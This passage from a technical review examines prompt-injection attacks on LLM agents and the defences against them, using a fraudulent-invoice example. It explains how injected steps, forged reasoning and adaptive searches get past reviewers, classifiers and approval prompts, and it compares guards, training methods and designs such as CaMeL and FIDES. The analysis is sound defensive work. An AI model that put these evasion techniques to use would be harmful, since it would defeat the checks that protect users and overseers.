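The formula assumes that an inserted step always achieves the attacker's goal unless the program stops. In fact, the planner may reject the step or write a plan in which it does no harm. Let s be the chance that the planner adopts the step and the attack would succeed if nothing stopped it. Then

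success = s × (1 − p(detect) × p(stop)).

Without enforcement the success rate is s, so s = 0.483. With enforcement it should be 0.483 × 0.29, or 14%, which is reasonably close to the study's 10.8% and within its confidence interval of 7–15%. Another result supports adding s. Even when the program only logged warnings and never stopped a run, the inserted step survived the first review in only about 62% of the closed-model runs.

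A single value for p(detect) still doesn't describe every model. On the five closed models, enforcement cut the average attack success rate from about 41% to 0.6%, which requires the reviewer to catch nearly 99% of the attacks. Repeated reviews may explain some of this high detection rate. If a reviewer caught 71% of attacks in each of three independent rounds, only 0.29³, or 2.4%, would get past all three. Wang's proof includes the number of rounds as an exponent, but the stated bound omits it. The assumption that rounds are independent is as doubtful here as it was for repeated exposure to an injection.

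Even with s included, the formula implies that a better reviewer doesn't help if p(stop) is zero. That conclusion depends on the set-up, in which the program kept restoring the malicious step, so a warning could never lead to a lasting correction. An attacker who sends an invoice can't keep rewriting the plan, so a model that reads a warning and removes the bad step might be protected even if the run continues.

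### Does the program really stop?

Ending a run is harder if the agent has started several actions at once. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of six agent frameworks, including the successor to AutoGen. Five of them can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, a parallel action went ahead while the person was still deciding.

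The invoice assistant might request approval and submit a payment in the same step. The payment could then go out while the clerk was reading the request, and clicking "reject" wouldn't reverse it. Khan also found actions that finished after the program had reported a cancellation or timeout.

Of 1,200 runs with live models, 215 leaked an action this way, and the leak happened every time a model put the two actions in one step. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't appear. However, an attacker can inject an instruction to combine the actions, as Khan demonstrated on one framework. An enforcement test should therefore check both what the tools did after the warning and whether the program reported that it had stopped.

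### Does a critic share the planner's blind spots?

In *PlanFlip*, Wang argues that a critic running on the planner's own model is nearly useless because the same text misleads both. On GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the critics accepted at least 95% of the attacked plans, although separate judge models rated these plans a worse fit for the user's goal than clean ones.

Some of Wang's other results count against this explanation. GPT-5 was also both planner and critic, yet as critic it objected to 68% of the attacked plans. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the judges that noticed the problem in its own plans. When Wang separately asked it to criticise its own plans, it flagged 30–100% of them, depending on the attack. (Those figures are from the paper's table; the text gives 0%.) So the same model can notice the deviation if it gets a different prompt or different material to read. GPT-4o flagged at most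 10% in that test, so the explanation may be right for that model.

Wang proposed two defences. In the first, the planner's own model scores how well each step fits the user's goal, and the program flags the plan if the average score is below 0.4. In the second, a model from another family writes a reference plan for the same goal without seeing the injected text. The program flags the original plan if its edit distance from the reference plan, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.4.

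Using the reference plan, the program flagged 43–89% of GPT-4o's attacked plans, 80–100% of Llama-3.3-70B's and 89–97% of GPT-5's. But Wang gives no false-alarm rate for this check, and two models may write quite different plans for the same task without any attack. Even one model's clean plans can differ considerably. The check also flagged all of DeepSeek-R1's attacked plans, although they were the same as its clean ones. Some of the flags were therefore probably caused by ordinary differences between plans rather than by the attack.

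Detection also lowered the reported success rate only slightly. With both defences on, the rate on Qwen-Plus fell from 69% to 62%, or about two runs in 32, even though the defences together had flagged 78–100% of that model's attacked plans in the main test. *PlanFlip*'s success rate is hard to interpret because it counts the critic's objections, but these results would be expected if the program logged the flags and continued.

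In the later study, Wang compared four defences with enforcement switched on, and review by another company's model came last.

| Defence | Overall attack success | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a clean plan, plus self-review | 1.1% | 0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Self-review | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 14.8% |
| New plan after each warning, up to three times | 5.3% | 0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
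| Review by another company's model | 10.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

The second model had a different job in each study, which may explain why this looks like a reversal of *PlanFlip*. In *PlanFlip* it wrote its own plan without seeing the attacker's text, while in the later study it judged the attacked plan. The later study's comparison with a clean plan is the closest equivalent to *PlanFlip*'s reference plan, and it had the best result of the four. Together, the studies suggest that keeping the attacker's text from the second model matters more than using a model from a different company. A proper test would have the same model write both plans, one with the injection in its prompt and one without.

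Wang instead explains the poor result by saying that companies train their models for safety in similar ways, so the models miss the same attacks. That could explain why review by another company's model works no better than self-review, but not why it works worse, since a model reviewing its own plan already has all the same blind spots as the planner.

A simpler explanation is that one of the reviewers was weak. All the failures occurred with GPT-5.5. If the columns name the planner, as seems likely, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed those plans, and Opus also missed attacks on its own plans. GPT-5.5 missed none when it reviewed plans from itself, Haiku or Opus. The 33.3% probably represents about nine runs, so this explanation is also tentative. Both papers are preprints under the same author's name, so neither independently confirms the other.

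Comparing plans can miss an attack that changes only a few steps. The later study measures the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all distinct steps that appear in only one of the two plans, and stops the run if it exceeds 0.6. Suppose an attacker replaces two of the invoice assistant's five steps. The plans share three of seven distinct steps, so the distance is 4/7, or about 0.57, and the run continues. *PlanFlip*'s edit distance would be exactly 0.4, which isn't above its threshold either. Deleting only the request for approval gives 0.2 on both measures.

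Wang also tested the plan comparison against an attacker who used the target's model to write eight versions of each malicious step. Depending on the type of attack, 56–60% evaded the check, usually with the first version, so the extra versions mattered little. Wang also reports success rates by model, from 2.5% on Haiku to 31.2% on Opus, so evading the check apparently doesn't always achieve the attacker's goal. Against the same defence, fixed attacks had a 0% success rate on Opus. Wang concludes that no single defence survives an adaptive attacker, but reports this test only for the plan comparison.

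There is independent evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of judge models from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.

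A standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of extra reviewers. If n reviewers have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis in which nine leading models from seven families were worth only about two votes. That implies a ρ of about 0.44, and with that correlation even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth no more than 2.3 votes. These studies measured ordinary mistakes, not responses to injections. Still, they make it unwise to multiply the reviewers' individual miss rates as if the reviewers were independent.

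### Does explicit reasoning protect the planner?

A model that writes out its reasoning might compare each step with the user's request and notice one that doesn't belong. DeepSeek-R1's plans did not change in *PlanFlip*, but this is weak evidence because the result may come from a recording fault and the other reasoning models had no such protection.

In the later study, attacks succeeded 50% of the time on ReAct, where the model writes a thought before each action, and 64% of the time on Reflexion. Wang suggests that the thoughts exposed the inserted action. But with only about 50 runs per loop, the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

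Reasoning models aren't reliably better reviewers either. Wang had ten open-weight models write different versions of a malicious step and measured how many got past each model's own review. R1-Llama-70B, which has extra training in reasoning, let through 96–99% of them, while the much smaller Gemma-3-12B let through 12–16%. Wang suggests that training in reasoning makes a model better at justifying a bad step than at objecting to it. Yet R1-Qwen-32B, also trained in reasoning, let through only 1–22%. Neither size nor training in reasoning predicted how well a model reviewed its steps, so a developer would have to test a particular reviewer before relying on it.

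Newer or more capable models aren't consistently safer as agents. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano. Small models may do well on such tests partly because they fail to carry out the attacker's task.

An attacker can also forge a model's written reasoning, as Illendula and colleagues showed. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), researchers inserted a harmful question and a short jailbreak into a model's reasoning while the user asked something harmless. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at resisting these short, irrelevant thoughts. Someone who sends the model an invoice can't write directly in its reasoning, but forged reasoning in the invoice may have a similar effect if the model mistakes it for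 its own.

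## How far do training and filtering protect the loop?

Self-review uses the model without further training. Developers can also train the model to resist injections, or put separate checks between the model and the text it reads or the tools it calls.

| Method | Where it acts | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Inside the model, at every call | The model should ignore a command in an invoice |
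| Marking external text as data | When the program adds a tool result to the context | The program puts markers around the invoice |
| Classifier | Before the tool result enters the context | A small model scans the invoice and blocks it if it looks like an attack |
| Guard model | After the model proposes a step, before the program carries it out | A second language model compares the draft payment with the clerk's request |

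### Ranking instructions by source

The training approach goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) by Wallace and colleagues. They compare a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Real operating systems give programs different privileges, and they want a model to treat instructions similarly, deferring to the more privileged one when two conflict. They generated conflicts between three levels of instruction and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher one.

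*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this to five levels, which raises the number of pairs that can conflict from three to ten. Its training method also penalises the model more for serious violations, such as letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules.

An instruction hierarchy only settles conflicts between instructions. The false debt of £1,900 doesn't conflict with the clerk's request to prepare the payments, so a model that always follows the hierarchy could still pay it.

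The surrounding program also has to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training teaches a model to give more weight to text with a privileged label. If the label is wrong, that training helps the attacker. Claude Code and Codex were exposed to this risk when they put compaction summaries back into the conversation as user messages.

### Marking and classifying external text

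Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. Microsoft uses it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the external text to keep the model focused on it. Both methods add a few tokens to the prompt and need no training. StruQ and Meta SecAlign put external text in its own part of the prompt and train the model to ignore instructions there.

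Classifiers are usually small models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. In *Spider-Sense*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to running such checks at every stage, because the delays add up over a long task and false alarms interrupt the user. Their agent asks for a check only when it senses a risk. The check compares the suspicious text with stored attack patterns and calls a language model only if it finds no close match. This design adds 8.3% to the running time. But if the agent mistakes an injection for an ordinary bill, it never asks for the check.

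### Training on the agent's own mistakes

According to *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), StruQ and Meta SecAlign were trained mainly on question-answering examples, which contain no multi-step tool use. The researchers instead start with correct runs of 402 tasks, such as booking a hotel, and insert injections into about 38% of the tool results. At each step, they sample three actions from the model they are about to train, some of which follow the injection. They then tell Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the injection is, and it writes a short reflection that restates the user's goal, identifies the injection, and explains why the correct action is better than the model's mistakes. The model being trained learns to write such a reflection before each action.

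The table shows results before and after this training.

| Model | Attack success, fixed attack | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% → 1.3% | 27.8% → 37.1% | 23.1% → 29.1% | 98.5% → 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% → 1.1% | 60.8% → 51.5% | 50.5% → 46.7% | 59.5% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% → 0.8% | 57.7% → 50.5% | 50.6% → 49.2% | Not reported |

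The fixed attack used a single template on AgentDojo, the simulated office environment. Both Qwen models completed fewer tasks after training, although the paper claims that the method preserves task performance. If there were 97 tasks, which would fit the percentages, Llama completed nine more after training and Qwen3-8B completed nine fewer.

For the adaptive attack, Wang and colleagues used RL-Hammer, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning against each target. They ran it on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that mostly tests single steps, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from the fixed attacks. The attacker's success rate against Meta SecAlign started low but reached 69.5% by the end of training.

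The comparison with the model's own mistakes seems to be essential. When the researchers left it out but kept the rest of the reflection, RL-Hammer succeeded in 65% of cases on Qwen3-8B, slightly more than on the untrained model. The model also has to write the reflection at run time. Without the reflection, the fixed attack's success rate rose from 1.1% to 14.3%. Asking the untrained model to reflect in this way lowered the rate only from 17.0% to 14.8%.

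Because the defence depends on written reflection, an attacker could plant a forged reflection in an invoice, written in the model's own style and concluding that the invoice is harmless. RL-Hammer might find this attack by chance, but a test of the defence should include it deliberately.

### Repairing the plan instead of blocking it

A guard model that only blocks steps can stop the three genuine payments along with the fraudulent one. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system whose guard can also send a step back for correction. Before any tool runs, the guard receives the user's task, the history and the proposed step. It returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update", with written feedback. After "update", the agent revises its step and the guard checks it again. If the guard hasn't approved a step after three attempts,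 the run ends without carrying it out.

In the accounts department, the guard could point out that the old debt has no matching order and tell the assistant to draft only the other payments.

The guard is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on recorded runs with feedback from GPT-5.4. Sun and colleagues tested it on agents attacked through tool results and compared it with TS-Guard, which only classifies steps as safe or unsafe. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of runs that completed the user's task.

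| Agent's model | No guard | TS-Guard | TRIAD's guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% / 1.6% | 4.2% / 0.6% | 6.1% / 61.6% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.2% / 57.7% | 4.4% / 30.6% | 7.7% / 75.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.7% / 36.4% | 4.0% / 13.2% | 6.1% / 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% / 70.4% | 3.5% / 52.3% | 11.4% / 72.8% |

TS-Guard stopped more attacks, but mostly by sacrificing the user's task. Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used their guard's base model without the special training. On average, it let through 5.4% of attacks and preserved 26.5% of tasks. After training, it let through 7.8% of attacks and preserved 72.7% of tasks.

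A warning in the agent's context can backfire, as it did when a monitor quoted injections to small models. TRIAD reduces this danger by also checking the revised step. But the injected text stays in the history, where both the agent and the guard read it, so an attacker can target the guard too. The tests used two fixed attack templates and no adaptive attacker. Sun and colleagues list new attacks and the added delay as limitations.

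### Attacks designed against the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Their automated attacks all ran in a loop that wrote candidate texts, scored how the defended system responded, and used the best candidates to write new ones. Some used gradients or reinforcement learning, while others had a language model mutate the best texts. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

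Two of the defences target only jailbreaks, and the attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. The table covers the other ten.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark text or repeat the request | Over 95% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate data from instructions | Success in every case |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% success |
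| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% success |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

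Most of the twelve defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% for Meta SecAlign.

A fixed test set can't show how well a defence copes with an attacker who chooses the wording. The test measures the average success rate of the attacks in the set, while an attacker looks for a single text with a high success rate. Suppose 1% of plausible wordings always work and the rest never do. A random set of wordings would give a success rate of about 1%, but an attacker who can try several hundred would probably find one that works.

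Real test sets are less representative than a random sample of attacks, because they contain attacks that developers already know and may have used in training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist attacks mainly by memorising known patterns rather than by recognising where text came from.

The adaptive results have limits too. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and feedback from the defended system, including the classifiers' confidence scores. An attacker who sends a malicious invoice gets no such feedback, unless the company uses a commercial assistant that anyone can subscribe to and practise on. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario and the automated search in 69%, but the human attackers were credited with a scenario if any one of them succeeded.

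Nasr and colleagues' results also suggest that the 17% attack success rate for self-reflection training might be higher under a stronger attack than RL-Hammer. Their search succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases, compared with 69.5% for RL-Hammer, although the tasks differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

### What developers report

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests on their models, which are much more robust than the small models in most research papers. The security company Gray Swan supplies one widely used set of attacks.

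| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success | Attacker | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect injections | Average per attempt | 0.21% | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | 1,810 collected attacks | On |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Collected attacks | Not stated |

The GPT-6 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an attack success rate of 3.77% against GPT-Red. OpenAI uses the same approach in training, so part of the improvement may be specific to this kind of attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such rates measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

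The Gray Swan attacks on Astra date from the first months of 2026, before its release, so they are a fixed set for this model, although a large and difficult one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Opus 5 from July. In that comparison, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI gives 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts. The two tests must have differed, so the gap between 8.5% and 2.0% isn't a fair measure of the difference between Astra and Opus 5.

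The way an agent interacts with the world can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are a random sample, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

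The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The results show how a low success rate per attempt can lead to a higher overall rate when attacks are repeated. The table compares them with what the repeated-exposure formula predicts for independent attempts.

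| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rate grows more slowly because every attempt fails in some scenarios. Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 showed the same clustering. But after 100 attempts, the attacker still succeeds more than half the time.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If a fraudster sends one invoice to each of 1,000 companies and each attack has a 0.2% chance of working, two succeed on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

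### When is this enough?

Marking adds almost no overhead, and a model with better training needs no extra program. Self-reflection training also shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning from an average of 452 tokens per step to 370. These methods also let the agent keep revising its plan as results come in, which some designs with stronger guarantees restrict. Most injections that Google and Forcepoint found on public websites were crude, and a trained model or a simple classifier would probably stop many of them. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every classifier they tested, still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

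Classifiers have more trouble with injections that fit the task. In those tests, many of the injections that got past them presented the attacker's action as part of a normal office procedure. A stricter classifier would catch more of these but also flag more harmless messages. Suppose it catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the clerk gets about 100 false alarms for each attack and may start dismissing the warnings without reading them.

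Adding more filters doesn't necessarily help, because an attacker can search for text that gets past all of them. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several filters combined. The filters may also miss the same attacks, as reviewers may.

The damage from a successful injection depends on what the agent can do. A company might accept a 2% failure rate from an assistant that only summarises invoices for a clerk who reads the originals. If the assistant can send money, the company needs a payment limit that holds even if the model, the classifier and the guard all fail.

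## Which system designs restore the missing properties, and what do they cost?

A payment limit works because the payment software enforces it, whatever text the model has read. Since an injection will sometimes fool the model, several system designs apply the same idea to the rest of the loop and restrict what a fooled model can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can reliably guarantee this, so each of their designs rules out some tasks to improve security.

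### A plan fixed before the assistant opens the mail

The simplest design is a plan-then-execute system in which the program refuses every tool call that isn't in the original plan. The invoice assistant could plan to search the mail, then look up the order and draft one payment for each invoice, then ask for approval.

Commands to delete an email or draft a second payment for the same invoice now have no effect, because the plan doesn't include those calls. But a model still has to read the invoice to fill in the planned payment, so the fraudster's account number ends up in that payment, and the false debt of £1,900 can become part of the amount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can rewrite the whole message, though it can't change the recipient.

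In a looser version called Tool Filter, the model picks the tools it needs at the start and the program disables the others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, against a fixed attack that assumes the attacker knows the available tools. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. Tool Filter can't stop an attack that uses only the tools the user's own task requires, and the fraudster needs just the payment tool.

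### A planner that never reads the invoice

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes values between them and shows the privileged model only the values' names.

In the accounts department, the privileged model would receive the name "invoice 2" instead of the invoice's text. It could query the quarantined model for the bank account in invoice 2 and get back another name, "account 2". It would then issue a payment to account 2, and the orchestrator would insert the account number. The note about the phone call would never reach the privileged model, so that model couldn't record it as a confirmed fact. The payment would still go to the fraudster, because the account number on the invoice is the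 fraudster's.

Costa and colleagues tested an extreme version in which the planner could only pass hidden values from one tool to another, with no second model to read them. No injection succeeded, even without further checks. But the agent completed an average of only 46.5% of the tasks across AgentDojo's four environments, compared with 84.3% for an unprotected agent.

Some agents keep raw tool results out of the main context by having a sub-agent read them and report back. If the report is free text, it can still include an attacker's claim, such as "new bank account confirmed by accounts". The program therefore has to restrict what the sub-agent may return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker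 who writes a malicious file can then only get that file onto the list, which they could also do by sending a real invoice.

*APPA* (2026) describes how to add isolation to an ordinary single-agent loop. The program opens an isolated branch when one is needed, instead of permanently splitting the system into several agents. The isolation confines the text the branch has read, but it can't undo actions the branch has already taken in the outside world.

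### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model. For the invoice assistant, the program might look like this:

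```
for message in search_mail("invoice"):
    invoice = open_attachment(message)
    number  = quarantined_model("Find the order number", invoice)
    account = quarantined_model("Find the bank account", invoice)
    amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount", invoice)
    order   = look_up_order(number)
    if account == order.account:
        draft_payment(account, amount)
    else:
        warn_clerk(invoice, order)
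ask_for_approval()
```

The altered account number makes the comparison fail, and the clerk gets a warning. Ordinary code compares the numbers, so the note about the phone call can't make it accept a mismatch. The note might cause the quarantined model to return the account number from the order instead of the altered one. The comparison would then succeed, but the payment would go to the real supplier.

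CaMeL's second line of defence is for cases where the planner writes a less secure program. If the program here had used the quarantined model to check whether the account was acceptable, the note could have made the model return "yes". Without the comparison in the program, the fraudster would not have needed the note.

The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits all their sources, so an account number that the quarantined model extracts from an invoice still counts as coming from the invoice. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that a developer has written for that tool. The policy takes the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. One policy for AgentDojo blocks a password change unless the new password comes from a trusted source.

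A policy that required a trusted account number would stop the fraudulent payment even if the program had no comparison. It would also stop the program above from paying genuine invoices, since `account` always comes from the sender. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example rule for bank transfers that also requires a trusted amount. An accounts department would probably need to accept amounts from invoices up to a limit and take account numbers from its own records.

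Nikolaou and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of 97 tasks, including 28 of 40 in the office environment but only 6 of 16 in the banking one. They didn't run an unprotected agent for comparison, so we can't tell how many failures are due to CaMeL and how many to a small model that writes poor programs. Both clearly contributed. On 22 tasks, the plan passed the checks but didn't do what the user wanted, both with CaMeL and with their own extension of it. On another 17, both systems blocked the plan.

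Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a model of all its possible paths, then uses a model checker to search those paths for rule violations. A rule can cover the order of steps, such as "no payment before the order lookup". It can also require something to happen eventually, such as a payment or a warning after every invoice, which CaMeL's checks on single calls can't express. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. The invoices can't influence this replanning because the assistant hasn't opened them yet.

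In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison only illustrates how the two systems differ. CaMeLoT can't replace run-time checks. It fully covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies, but most of the others depended on facts such as who has access to a file when the plan runs.

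### FIDES: labels without a fixed program

CaMeL's planner has to write the program without seeing any results. FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time but limits its choices with information-flow control. Each value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it.

1. When a tool returns data, the program labels each field. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out trusted.
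2. If a field has a stricter label than the context, the program stores it as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it. If it opens an untrusted variable, the whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every later decision.
4. Before a tool call, the program fills in the variables and checks the labels of the decision and of the arguments against the policy for that tool.
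5. The result gets the combined label of the decision, the arguments and any data the tool has read.

As with the invoice summary earlier, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. For secrecy, the program lets someone read the result only if they may read every input. If Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carl another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

FIDES applies two main kinds of policy. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted decision. A message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. Some tools need to satisfy only one of these conditions.

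The following trace shows what happens to the invoice with the altered account number.

| Step | Value | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks for the payments | Request | Trusted |
| The assistant opens the attachment | Invoice, hidden in a variable | Untrusted |
| The quarantined model finds the account | The fraudster's account number | Untrusted |
| The quarantined model finds the order number | A genuine order number | Untrusted |
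| The assistant looks up the order | The order, with the supplier's real account | Untrusted, because the order number was |
| The planner orders a payment to the account on the invoice | Payment call | Decision trusted, account untrusted |

Whether FIDES catches the fraud depends on the policy for the last step. If the policy checks only the decision, the payment goes through, because the planner has read only the clerk's request and the names of variables. Costa and colleagues used policies of this kind on AgentDojo. If the policy also requires a trusted account number, the program blocks the call.

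The fifth row causes another difficulty. The developer may want the assistant to pay the account on the order, which comes from the company's own database. The strict rule treats that account as untrusted too, because text from a stranger determined which order the assistant looked up. This makes sense because the fraudster could quote another supplier's order number. But the lookup can only return accounts already on file, so a developer could reasonably write an exception for it. The fraudster could then cause a payment to the wrong supplier, though not to an account of their own.

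Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES provides explicit secrecy for secret data, a weaker property than full non-interference. It covers secret data that flows directly into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. They consider full non-interference too strict because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

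### Task success, attacks and approvals

With its policies switched on, FIDES let no injections through on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers checked these by hand and rejected them. Without the policies, 21 injections succeeded because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed instructions inside it.

The test used only one fixed attack template, which would be weak evidence that a filter works. This limitation matters less here because the policy checks labels rather than wording, so a more persuasive command doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who knew the policies would instead put false values in the arguments, and the test provides little evidence about how well the system resists this.

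FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks with GPT-4o, down from 84.3% for the unprotected agent. An ordinary agent that hides nothing completed 42% under the same policies, so hiding untrusted text recovered some of the loss. The gain from hiding it was twice as large with the reasoning model o1.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make these designs look worse than they are. An unprotected agent may act without asking anyone, but many real agents ask a person before they do anything with consequences. A fair comparison would therefore measure how much each agent can do before it has to ask. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

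They ran four agents on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-5. The approvals are totals for the tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
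| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The ordinary agent needed about three approvals for every four completed tasks, while PRUDENTIA needed about one for every eleven. The result depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did (42.5% versus 50.3%), probably because the weaker model had trouble planning around the rules.

These runs contained no attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one, which guarantees an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo. They did measure attacks on WASP, a benchmark in which browser agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit. Injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted PRUDENTIA. With every model, PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many of the users' tasks as the ordinary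 agent, apparently because hidden injections couldn't confuse it, and it needed no approvals. But the tasks were only to upvote or comment on a post, which an agent can do without reading it.

The extra steps make each task more expensive. On the banking tasks with GPT-4o, the ordinary agent with labels averaged 2.9 model turns and 0.4 cents per task, FIDES 4.5 turns and 1.5 cents, and PRUDENTIA 6.2 turns and 3.9 cents. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce these costs. Even PRUDENTIA's roughly tenfold increase adds only a few cents per invoice, which is little compared with the cost of the clerk's time.

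### Tasks that depend on what the agent has just read

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent often can't know its next step until it has read something. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 defences and concluded that 34 can't handle such tasks. They distinguish five types of these tasks, and the table gives examples for the invoice assistant.

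| What depends on the text | Task | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Use the draft tool for this payment | The text redirects the agent to the transfer tool |
| A value | Copy the account number from the invoice | The number is the fraudster's |
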